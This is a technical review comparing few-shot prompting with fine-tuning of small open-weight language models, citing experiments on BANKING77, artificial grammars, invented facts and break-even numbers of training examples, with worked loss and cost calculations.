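# Few-shot prompting or fine-tuning: when a few thousand examples let a small open-weight model beat a larger one

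## What are in-context learning and fine-tuning?

In-context learning (ICL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) are two ways of teaching a language model a task from worked examples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) based on the text so far, including the prompt, and on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. ICL puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, while SFT uses the examples to adjust the weights, after which the prompt need not include them.

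The choice between prompting and fine-tuning matters in practice to anyone who could either pay for a large model by the token or run a small open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the small ones in this report mostly have 0.5 to 14 billion. When both models are only prompted, the large one normally does better. Fine-tuning the small model on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, often written by a program or another model, sometimes makes it better than the large one on the task those examples cover. It is less clear how often this happens, whether the gain remains when the task changes a little, and why more training sometimes undoes it.

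Sorting customer messages is a convenient task for illustrating the two methods. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) released BANKING77 in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*. It is a set of 13,083 messages to a bank, each with one of 77 labels for what the customer wants. Some labels are similar. "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" belongs under "card lost", while "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" belongs under "link to existing card". Both messages contain the words "lost card", so a model needs examples to learn how to tell the two labels apart.

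### In-context learning

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) gives a typical prompt for this task. It opens with an instruction and the list of permitted categories. Then come the demonstrations, each a customer message followed by its correct category, and last the new message with the category left blank. Write $d_i = (x_i, y_i)$ for the $i$-th demonstration and $x$ for the new message. The model draws its answer from

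$$y \sim p_\theta(y \mid d_1, \dots, d_k, x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, which are the same before and after. Whatever the model gains from the demonstrations exists only while it processes that prompt, so the next message needs the demonstrations again. With up to a few dozen of them the method goes by the name few-shot prompting, and with hundreds or more, many-shot.

Sorting has a fixed list of possible answers, so sampling is unnecessary. One computes the probability of each of the 77 labels and takes the highest. This is the rule in both *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) and *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026). The newer paper is about which demonstrations to include. A common method is to score every labelled message by its similarity to the new one and insert the top $k$, although similar messages are not always useful.

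### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT takes the same pairs of message and label and changes $\theta$ until the model gives the labels high probability. The quantity it lowers, the loss, is the summed negative log-probability of the answer tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the correct answer and $y_{<t}$ the answer tokens before it. Suppose the label "card lost" consists of two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.8$, or about 0.92. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, the loss drops to about 0.16. For each small batch of examples, the training program calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves it a little in that direction. Most programs divide the summed loss by the number of tokens to make batches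 comparable.

The formula counts only the answer tokens. The model could also learn to predict the customer's message, but the usual practice is to "mask" the prompt, meaning to leave its tokens out of the loss. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains why with a record of 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 answer tokens. Without a mask, about 95% of the terms in the loss would concern the prompt, and training would mostly teach the model to reproduce what users type. With a mask, the model still processes the prompt to predict each answer token, and still learns how the answer depends on it. Hugging Face's training library masks the prompt by default for data in prompt-and-answer form, according to its documentation, *SFT Trainer*. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model of that name, describes the same practice.

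It is less certain that full masking is the best setting. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models of the time with ten weights on the prompt tokens, from 0 (fully masked) to 1. The weight made a measurable difference only for data whose answers were much shorter than the prompts, as in message sorting. For such data, a weight of roughly 0.24 was best overall, but the gain on multiple-choice and short-answer tests was under two percentage points. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the weights on both prompt and answer tokens in 525 training runs on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The conventional setting did not have the best average score in any of their 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average.

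That figure probably overstates the benefit of the alternative. It compares the conventional setting with the best of 35, chosen using the same benchmarks that supply the score, and the highest of 35 noisy results tends to look good whatever the method. Both studies also trained general assistants rather than models for one narrow task. For a task like BANKING77, masking the prompt remains a reasonable default.

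### LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and the result is a complete second copy of the model for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way that has since become standard for small projects. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W$ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The user picks a small rank $r$, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. $A$ reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers and $B$ expands them again, so training can change the layer's output only along $r$ directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to one task needs few such directions. $B$ starts as all zeros, so $BA$ is also zero and training begins from the original model.

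A typical matrix in a model of about 7 billion parameters is 4,096 by 4,096, so it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.8% as many.

The savings are largest in memory, because the usual training algorithms store extra values for every parameter they adjust. On GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, with only some of the matrices adapted, the trained part took up 35 megabytes. Storing one base model and the trained parts for a hundred tasks would therefore take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W$, and the model then runs as fast as before. In their tests, LoRA matched full fine-tuning or did slightly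 better, though that depends on how much there is to learn.

### What each method costs, and when

With ICL, every query has to include the demonstrations. BANKING77 messages average 12 words, so a demonstration with its label and layout might take 30 tokens. At that length, ten demonstrations for each of the 77 labels take up 23,100 tokens, followed by a new message of perhaps 20. A fine-tuned model needs the message and at most a short instruction.

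Providers now reduce this cost with prompt caching. They store the intermediate results for the unchanging start of a prompt and charge less for reusing them. At OpenAI's current rates for most of its recent models, ten requests with the same opening cost 2.15 times the price of processing it once, compared with 10 times without a cache. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a model it recommends for classification, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.01 per million cached ones. For a thousand messages, the 23,100 tokens of demonstrations would cost about $2.30 uncached and $0.23 cached, excluding the small charge for filling the cache. Anthropic's cache expires after five minutes without use unless the customer pays for a longer period, and both companies require the opening to match exactly. Retrieval therefore loses most of the saving, because it picks fresh demonstrations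 for each message.

Fine-tuning puts most of the cost at the start. By a standard estimate, training takes three times as much computation per token as use, so five passes over the 770 examples take about as much as 15 uncached queries to the same model with all 770 in the prompt. That is very little computation, but it excludes the work of choosing settings and hosting the result. The model one would otherwise prompt is also usually different and larger, so the number of queries after which fine-tuning becomes cheaper depends on current prices. If the bank adds a 78th category, a fine-tuned model needs new training, whereas a prompt needs only a few new lines.

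### Epochs, validation loss and test sets

An epoch is one full pass over the training set. Models are usually trained for more epochs on smaller sets. When Casanueva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older model with 340 million parameters, they used 50 epochs with 10 examples per label, 18 with 30 examples per label, and 5 with the whole training set. In each case the model processed roughly 40,000 to 50,000 examples, counting repeats.

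Training repeatedly on the same examples is risky because the model can lower its loss by memorising them. Setting some examples aside makes it possible to detect this by computing the validation loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model gives to their correct answers. If the validation loss rises while the training loss still falls, the model is overfitting. Validation loss and accuracy need not move together, because classification accuracy depends only on which label the model ranks first, while the loss also depends on how confident the model is when it is wrong. When there is very little data, holding out examples for validation also leaves noticeably fewer for training.

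A test is in-distribution when its items come from the same source as the training items, as the 3,080 test messages in BANKING77 do. BERT's accuracy on them was 83.4% after training on 10 examples per label, 90.0% with 30 and 93.7% with the full training set. Six years later, *DeepOpen* (2026) reports 94.1% for the best run of another small classifier and lists 94.35% for a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which is nearly 18 times as large. On such tests, a larger model adds very little accuracy once there are enough training examples.

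An out-of-distribution test differs from the training data in some stated way. For example, it might use messages from another bank, messages in Spanish, or messages that contain two requests at once. A model that scores 94% on the original test may score lower on any of these. It may rely on a shortcut, such as a phrase that happened to appear with one label in the training messages, and that shortcut will still produce correct answers on a test with similar phrasing.

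### Where the question came from

That worry was part of the original case for prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 when the normal way to get good results was to fine-tune on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. Brown and colleagues objected that such data is often hard to collect, and that a powerful model trained on a narrow set can exploit accidental patterns in it, so that its benchmark scores exaggerate its ability. They did not fine-tune GPT-3. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, it scored 64.3% with only an instruction and 71.2% with demonstrations, matching the best systems that also answered without looking anything up. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that it trailed fine-tuned models on many other tasks. Its prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations. At 30 tokens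 per demonstration, one example of every BANKING77 label would not fit.

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) answered in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* that fine-tuning could work with equally little data. They trained T0, an open model with 11 billion parameters, on 20 to 70 examples per task. Like LoRA, their method left the original weights unchanged, but it learned multipliers for the model's internal signals instead of adding matrices. They ran 1,000 steps of eight examples each, or about 160 epochs for a task with 50 examples.

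| Model | Use of the examples | Accuracy on nine held-out datasets | Computation per prediction (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 11 billion, fine-tuned | training | 72.4% | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| T0, 11 billion | none | 66.9% | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | in the prompt | 66.6% | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | in the prompt | 60.3% | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |

The tuned model was about a sixteenth the size of the largest GPT-3, and each prediction took roughly a thousandth of the computation. Training took half an hour on one graphics processor and used as much computation as 20 few-shot predictions by GPT-3. On RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 training examples each, the tuned model scored 75.8%, compared with 62.7% for GPT-3 and 73.5% for people.

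The second row of the table shows that T0 matched GPT-3 before it was trained on any examples of the new task. T0 had already been fine-tuned on a large mixture of other tasks phrased as instructions. Training on a few dozen examples of the new task then added 5.5 points. The experiment therefore supports the claims that broad earlier training can make up for a sixteenfold difference in size and that a little task-specific training helps further. It does not show that a few dozen examples would be enough for a small model without that earlier training to beat a large one. Liu and colleagues also tested only tasks with a fixed list of answers, and part of the gain came from two additional loss terms designed for such tasks.

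Both papers are now dated. GPT-3 had none of the instruction training that is routine today, and the limit on how many demonstrations fit in a prompt has almost disappeared. Anthropic's price list has a separate rate for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, and a prompt of that length could hold over 3,000 BANKING77 messages with their labels.

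## Given the same model and the same examples, which method learns more?

The T0 model that beat GPT-3 in 2022 was smaller, had different earlier training, and learned the new tasks from weight updates instead of a prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much the method contributed. Measuring that requires giving the same model the same examples, once in the prompt and once as training data. The few studies that did this appear to disagree. Fine-tuning did better on artificial grammars, in-context learning did far better on invented facts, and the better method for ordinary sentence pairs depended on the model's size.

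### Why earlier comparisons conflicted

Many earlier comparisons changed more than the method. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) criticised one by Si and colleagues, who had found in-context learning more robust than fine-tuning when the test data changed. Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 only a few demonstrations but fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has about a 500th of the parameters, on a full training set. Their conclusion may be right for those two models, but it is weak evidence about the two methods.

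Insufficient training is harder to notice. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) points out that one study favouring ICL had fine-tuned for a single epoch and another for two to five. With 100 examples in batches of eight, one epoch updates the weights 13 times. In the paper's own experiments, the best epoch was typically around the 7th or 8th for Llama 2 models, the 12th for OPT and the 37th for Llama 3, so stopping at five would have made fine-tuning look worse than it is.

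The test questions may also have been in the models' pretraining data. Ghosh and colleagues suspect this of Qwen2.5 7B, a model from 2024. It did much better than the others on MNLI, a public dataset from 2018, both when prompted and when fine-tuned. Qwen could be a better model, but if the suspicion is correct, a comparison on MNLI partly measures which method is better at retrieving memorized answers.

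They derived three conditions for a fair comparison from these problems. First, both methods must get the same examples and run at their best settings. Second, the task must be exactly defined and new to every model, and it should not depend on an instruction, because models interpret instructions differently. Third, the score must mean the same thing for a prompted model and a fine-tuned one. They did not equalise computation, which the two methods use at different stages.

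### Sixteen examples and seven model sizes

Mosbach and colleagues had met some of these conditions three years earlier. They used seven open OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and shared the same pretraining data. They either gave each model 16 examples as demonstrations or fine-tuned it on them for 40 epochs. The examples came from MNLI or RTE, two datasets of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second.

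The out-of-distribution test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words. "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", but a model that has learned to answer yes whenever two sentences share many words will say that it does.

On new pairs from the same collection as the examples, the two methods did about equally well. Neither did brilliantly: the largest prompted model averaged 71.4% on MNLI and 61.7% on RTE, with only two possible answers to choose from. On HANS, fine-tuning had the following lead over ICL, in percentage points of average accuracy:

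| Size of the OPT model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | +1 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

The zeros at the top and bottom of the table have different causes. The small models learned almost nothing by either method, while at 30 billion parameters both methods worked. With RTE examples, the prompted models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters all had practically the same HANS score, as one would expect if none of them had learned the task from the prompt. The large leads in between are therefore mostly due to fine-tuning starting to work at a smaller model size than ICL did. That is also why the fine-tuned 6.7-billion model could slightly outscore the prompted 30-billion one.

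Mosbach and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning also does better at 30 billion parameters, but they appear to have based this on checkpoints (saved states of the model during training) chosen for their scores on HANS. The table uses checkpoints chosen by accuracy on ordinary pairs, and it shows no advantage for fine-tuning at that size. The choice of checkpoint matters because accuracy on HANS sometimes changed sharply within a few dozen training steps. Scores on 50 randomly selected HANS items correlated at 0.99 with scores on the full set, so choosing a good checkpoint takes little data.

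Results also varied a lot between runs that differed only in which 16 examples the model got. With demonstrations from MNLI, the 30-billion-parameter model did well on HANS in four runs out of ten. On a third dataset, which tests recognising duplicate questions, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models beat always giving the more common answer. With one run per method, a researcher could have found almost any ranking. The overall pattern still held in another model family, Pythia, where fine-tuning led by up to eight points at equal size, and LoRA gave nearly the same results as full fine-tuning.

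These models are now old, and OPT had no instruction training. Its context window was also too short to hold 32 RTE examples, so the experiment could not show how well either method works with many examples.

### Learning an artificial grammar

Ghosh and colleagues removed both the limit of 16 examples and the risk of contamination by inventing languages. A small grammar in the style of theirs shows how the experiment works:

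$$S \to A\,B \mid B\,A \qquad A \to 3\,1 \mid 1\,2\,3 \qquad B \to 8\,7 \mid 9\,8\,7$$

The bar means "or", and each option has probability one half. Producing a string means starting with $S$, choosing one of its two expansions, and then expanding $A$ and $B$. The grammar allows eight strings, including 3187, 12387 and 987123, each with probability 1/8. Changing one digit of 3187 gives 3287, a near miss that the grammar cannot produce.

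Suppose one model has learned only that strings consist of the digits 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, and gives each a probability of one sixth at every position. Its loss is $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ per token on both the valid string 3187 and the invalid string 3287. That is much lower than its loss before it had any examples, when it would have spread its probability over its whole vocabulary, but it still cannot tell valid strings from invalid ones. A model that has learned the grammar gives 3187 a probability of 1/8, a loss of about 0.52 per token, and gives 3287 almost no probability.

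The test therefore compares losses on valid strings with losses on near misses. Suppose three valid strings have losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and three near misses have losses of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The valid string has the lower loss in eight of the nine possible pairs of a valid string and a near miss, so the score, known as the AUC, is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

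Raw loss would be a poor substitute for ranking valid strings against invalid ones. When Ghosh and colleagues added examples, the loss fell on nearly valid strings as well as on valid ones. The two methods' losses are also not on the same scale, because a prompted model processes a long run of examples before the test string and a fine-tuned model does not. Ranking removes this difference in scale because it compares strings within one method, where valid and invalid strings go through the same prompt and the same weights.

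The real grammars had four or more levels of rules and produced strings of very roughly 50 tokens. The experiment tested 18 open-weight models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. It used 1 to 1,024 training strings and 1,024 test strings, and gave the models no instructions. Fine-tuning updated every weight for up to 50 epochs, and the score came from the best epoch. For in-context learning, the prompt contained the same strings, either once or repeated up to 16 times, and repetition made the results worse.

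Fine-tuning did better than ICL on new strings from the same grammar. All 18 models reached an AUC above 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512. ICL was behind in most models, and the gap grew with the number of examples, although ICL came close in Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average ICL AUC for each model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral. More demonstrations would not have closed the gap for every model, because Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B stopped improving well before their 128,000-token limit, and their loss rose again near it.

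ICL also depended on which symbols the grammar used. When the researchers kept the rules but replaced the digits with tokens that rarely appear in pretraining data, ICL in Qwen2.5 7B got much worse, while fine-tuning did not. A task full of unusual product codes might have the same effect.

### Does size matter less after fine-tuning?

Ghosh and colleagues report that larger models are better at ICL on these grammars but not at fine-tuning. Fine-tuned on a few hundred strings, a model with half a billion parameters matched one with 13 billion. If that holds for a practical task, fine-tuning both improves the small model and removes the larger model's advantage.

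This may be true only of some tasks. Learning a grammar requires no knowledge of the world, so the training strings contain everything the model needs. The scores also stop at 1, so they would not show any remaining advantage of the large models there. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found that larger models need less fine-tuning data on natural language. Similarly, in the OPT experiments, the smallest models trained on up to 128 examples improved on ordinary sentence pairs but still did badly on HANS.

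Larger models were not consistently better at ICL. The 18 models fall into seven families if Llama 2 and Llama 3 are counted separately, and the largest model was the best at ICL in only three of them. Qwen2.5 0.5B ranked above Llama 2 7B and Mistral 12B, and Llama 3.1 8B ranked second to last. How a model was pretrained seems to matter more for ICL than its size, at least below 13 billion parameters. All 18 were base models without instruction training, so the ranking may not apply to the chat models that people usually prompt.

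### When the rules change

For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers changed one to five of the grammar's rules after the model had learned it. In the toy grammar, one such change would be replacing 1 2 3 with 1 3 2. Neither method had an advantage. Both coped with one changed rule and did poorly with more.

This tie is not very informative, because no learner could work out the new rules from the old strings. The test measures how much a model tolerates small violations of a pattern, not whether it can draw a conclusion from what it has learned. On MNLI, where the change was from one genre of text to another, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better both within and across genres. They attribute the discrepancy to contamination and to the vague boundary between genres. Another possible explanation is that a change of genre leaves the skill itself intact, so whichever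 method taught it better would still do better.

Two methods can also reach equal scores in different ways. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B pairs of integers below 100, each with a made-up label, "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated the labels. With the same examples in the same order, ICL and fine-tuning improved at a similar rate and had similar accuracy with 200 examples per label.

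The two methods made different mistakes, however. The prompted model's boundary was pulled towards the diagonal, as if the label depended on which number was larger. When the demonstrations alternated strictly between the labels, the model continued the pattern, so it gave every new pair the same label regardless of the numbers. This is a reason to shuffle the demonstrations. Fine-tuning showed a weaker pull towards the diagonal, but it erased much of the information about individual inputs from the model's middle layers, leaving little more than the label. LoRA reduced this effect.

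### Invented facts

The result most favourable to ICL concerns facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash information that cannot have been in its pretraining data. One dataset, by Berglund and colleagues, describes fictional celebrities. A training sentence might state that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The test supplies the description and compares the probabilities the model assigns to four names, one of them correct.

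With all 3,600 training examples in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning on them, its accuracy was near zero, although guessing would have given 25%. This happened because the training set also contained other celebrities whose names did come after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always gave one of those names a higher probability, whatever the description.

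Berglund and colleagues had named this failure the reversal curse, and it follows fairly directly from the training objective. Training on a sentence with the name first lowers the loss by raising $p_\theta(\text{description} \mid \text{name})$. The test requires $p_\theta(\text{name} \mid \text{description})$, which does not appear in the loss for that sentence. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use either half to find the other.

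Results on simple inferences were similar but less extreme. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 69 training examples such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." and tested whether the model would conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because word association happens to give the right answer for some forms of the argument, but ICL did much better. On a hundred comparisons between invented creatures ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), ICL again led on the reversed versions, though by less than with the celebrities. The made-up words may be part of the reason, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also hurt ICL considerably.

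Their largest dataset imitates an encyclopedia, with 2,200 short documents about 110 invented categories. Members of a category inherit its properties. Here fine-tuning by itself got some reversals right. If the documents state that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, a model has another way to conclude that eagles are birds. ICL was still better overall, but it had little advantage when the documents gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest.

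With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, however, ICL on this dataset did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including the syllogisms. ICL's advantage on facts therefore requires a model that is good at using a long prompt, and many small models are not.

### Writing the inferences into the training data

Lampinen and colleagues proposed using ICL to improve fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they prompted a model to write inferences from the training data. In one approach, they had it rephrase and reverse one sentence at a time, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also yielded "zax are shorter than trillips". In another, they put the whole dataset in the context and asked for conclusions connecting one document with the others. They then fine-tuned on the original data and the inferences together. This brought fine-tuning roughly level with ICL on the celebrities and often above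 it on the encyclopedia. It also worked for the smaller Flash-8B.

A year later, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested this remedy by training Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of invented facts and adding written inferences for only one. The additions made no measurable difference for the other set. The model had learned the extra statements but not how to reverse facts in general. They suspect that even the gain on strict reversals, where the answer can't be worked out from any other fact, came from inferences that matched the test questions exactly. That is a problem for an experiment on generalisation but not for a user, who can add the statements that future questions will require.

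The newer model was no better at reversals by itself. After ordinary fine-tuning on the celebrities, giving it 16 attempts per question did not help. Chaudhry and colleagues then used RL fine-tuning to teach it to write a reasoning trace before answering. This brought it close to ICL on syllogisms, and it also helped with facts they had not used in the RL training. On reversals, the model got some answers right by listing names it could remember, recalling the description of each, and stopping when one matched. This method needs only the name-to-description direction the model had learned, but it fails if the right name never comes up, and ICL remained well ahead.

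Changing the training objective can help too. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, and got close to 0% on reversed facts with the standard loss. They then preceded each training sentence with a copy that had some words blanked out, so that the model sometimes had to fill in the name from the description. Accuracy rose to 45.0% on the celebrities and 16.7% on the nonsense comparisons, but went back to zero if they never blanked out the name. Measurements of the model's internal activations suggested that it stored the two directions of each fact as separate entries. This fits the earlier finding that written inferences helped only the facts they covered.

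### A skill, a pattern or a fact?

Differences in what the tests require explain most of the disagreement. Fine-tuning raises the probability of new strings from the same grammar, so it unsurprisingly does well on them. A reversed fact depends on a probability that the training did not target. A pretrained model already has some ability to judge the sentence pairs, so 16 examples can do little more than show it what the task is. With either method, that works only if the model is large enough.

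An experiment by Lampinen and colleagues supports this reading. They invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, somewhat like taking a derivative. ICL did better with few examples but barely improved with more, whereas fine-tuning kept improving. The grammar results were similar, except that ICL had no early lead. The difference may come from the models, since Gemini 1.5 Flash is probably better at using a prompt than most open models of up to 13 billion parameters.

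No study has yet run all three kinds of test on the same models, so the effects of content type and model quality can't be fully separated. The finding that ordinary fine-tuning fails on reversed facts is more secure, because it appears in models as different as Gemma 3 4B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results for Flash-8B make it less certain that prompting a small model would do better.

Fine-tuning suits the bank in the earlier example for sorting messages into 77 categories, because the model has to learn a pattern. The bank's price list, however, is a collection of facts. A model fine-tuned on "The Gold account costs £12 a month" may still be unable to answer which account costs £12 a month. The bank would do better to put the price list in the prompt, or else to state every fact in both directions in the training data.

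## How many examples does a small model need to overtake a larger prompted one?

The break-even point is the number of training examples at which a fine-tuned small model catches up with a larger prompted one. Published estimates range from about 50 to 9,000 examples, and on some tasks the small model did not catch up at any amount of data tested.

### Two break-even points

Scores vary between runs with the choice of examples and the random starting point. Let $m_F(n)$ and $s_F(n)$ be the mean and standard deviation of the fine-tuned model's score with $n$ training examples, and $m_P$ and $s_P$ those of the prompted model. The average break-even point is the smallest $n$ for which

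$$m_F(n) > m_P$$

The variance-adjusted break-even point compares a bad run of the fine-tuned model with a good run of the prompted one:

$$m_F(n) - s_F(n) > m_P + s_P$$

Suppose a prompted model averages 80 points with a standard deviation of 3, so that a good run scores 83. A small model might then have these scores:

| Training examples | Mean score | Standard deviation | Mean minus one deviation |
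|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74 | 6 | 68 |
| 100 | 81 | 4 | 77 |
| 200 | 84 | 2 | 82 |
| 400 | 86 | 1 | 85 |

The average break-even point is 100 examples and the variance-adjusted one is 400. If the runs are independent and normally distributed, the prompted model has a 42% chance of winning when each method is run once with 100 examples, and about a 3% chance with 400.

Both definitions come from Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*. They call the second the worst case, which is a little strong for one standard deviation, since a gap that only just meets the condition still leaves the prompted model an 8% to 16% chance of winning a single comparison. Some allowance for variation is still necessary with small training sets. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*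 (2026) compares ways of dividing examples between SFT and RL fine-tuning, and its main analysis excludes budgets below 5,000 examples, partly because the ranking of the options fluctuated at those sizes.

### Eight classification tasks

Pecher and colleagues tested eight models on eight English classification datasets. They fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which have little more than 100 million parameters each. The prompted models were Flan-T5 base, Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and GPT-4o mini. The training sets started at one example per class and grew roughly exponentially, in most cases up to the full dataset. The researchers repeated each fine-tuning experiment 100 times and the others 20 times, except for GPT-4o mini, which they ran 10 times because of its cost. They scored the models by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class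 and averages the results across classes.

The table gives the number of examples at which the best fine-tuned model overtook the best prompted one. The first number in each cell is the average break-even point and the second is the variance-adjusted one.

| Dataset | Task | Against an instruction only | Against ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | intent, 7 classes | 30 / 40 | 50 / never |
| DBPedia | topic, 14 classes | 40 / 40 | 50 / 100 |
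| TREC | question type, 6 classes | 30 / 50 | 250 / 600 |
| AG News | news topic, 4 classes | 40 / 60 | 300 / 800 |
| MRPC | same meaning or not | 350 / 500 | 375 / 700 |
| CoLA | grammatical or not | 350 / 700 | 500 / never |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions on a passage | 4,250 / 6,000 | 5,000 / never |
| SST2 | positive or negative sentiment | 350 / 900 | 9,000 / 20,000 |

The median break-even point in the table's ICL column is about 340 labelled samples and the mean is about 1,900, both well above the average of 100 in the paper's subtitle. The subtitle's figure is presumably lower because it averages over all the prompted models, including the weak ones. The table is the better guide for someone who would otherwise prompt the best model available.

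Allowing for variance between runs typically doubled or tripled the number of examples needed. "Never" means that the fine-tuned model did not meet the stricter condition even with all the data, but it did not necessarily perform badly. On SNIPS, Llama 3 with demonstrations was about as good as the fine-tuned models, so even a small spread between runs can be as large as the difference between the methods.

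### Why yes/no tasks took more data

Small models needed a few hundred examples to overtake larger prompted ones on the multi-class datasets and up to 9,000 on the binary ones. Pecher and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes and to how much language understanding a task requires, but they did not vary the two separately.

A label chosen from 14 equally common classes carries about 3.8 bits of information, compared with one bit for a yes or no, so a model can learn more from each multi-class example. All four multi-class tasks also involve sorting texts by topic or type, which a model can often identify from a few words, whereas answering a BoolQ question requires working out what a passage implies. A few hundred yes/no labels show a model the format of the answer but do little to improve its reading. BERT failed to beat most of the other methods on BoolQ even with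 the full training set, so what a model learned in pretraining matters a lot there.

That explanation doesn't fit SST2, a fairly easy task of judging whether a film review is positive. The fine-tuned model needed only 350 examples to overtake a model given an instruction, but 9,000 to overtake one given demonstrations. Its learning curve was probably almost flat by then, so it needed many more examples to overtake a slightly better model.

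A prompted model may also be harder to overtake if its earlier training included the dataset used in the comparison. With ICL, Flan-T5 did better than the larger models on SST2 and AG News, and Pecher and colleagues suspect that it had been trained on both datasets. On AG News, RoBERTa needed 300 examples to overtake Flan-T5 but only 50 to overtake the best of Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini. The number of examples needed therefore does not always rise with the size of the prompted model.

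All the models used the same prompt, developed on Mistral 7B, which may have held the others back. The ICL scores come from the best number of demonstrations tried, which favours prompting. The larger prompted models date from 2023 and 2024, and with a better one, every break-even point would require more examples, as SST2 illustrates.

The fine-tuned models are even older and are smaller than most open-weight models that people fine-tune today. Pecher and colleagues also trained Flan-T5, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. With 10 labelled examples, these scored almost as well as they did with the full dataset, and with few examples they consistently beat the larger prompted models. BERT or RoBERTa needed up to 20,000 examples to overtake them. But the trained Mistral and Zephyr still had demonstrations in their prompts, and most of the change with more data came from the demonstrations rather than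 the training. The experiment therefore does not give a clean break-even point for a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model.

### Break-even points outside that experiment

Other experiments found break-even points in the same range. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports on models that rate texts on a scale, such as how much fear of immigration they express. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 pairs of texts, almost matched Qwen2.5 72B prompted with five demonstrations. On a dataset about political grandstanding, DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, beat the best prompting method on correlation with the reference ratings after training on 500 pairs. It needed more to match that method's average error, so the break-even point can depend on the measure.

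A language model can supply the labels instead of people. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026), a prompted language model marked the named entities in unlabelled sentences, and a BERT-based model trained on those labels. The BERT-based model overtook many-shot prompting after 1,000 to 1,500 sentences and improved little after about 2,500.

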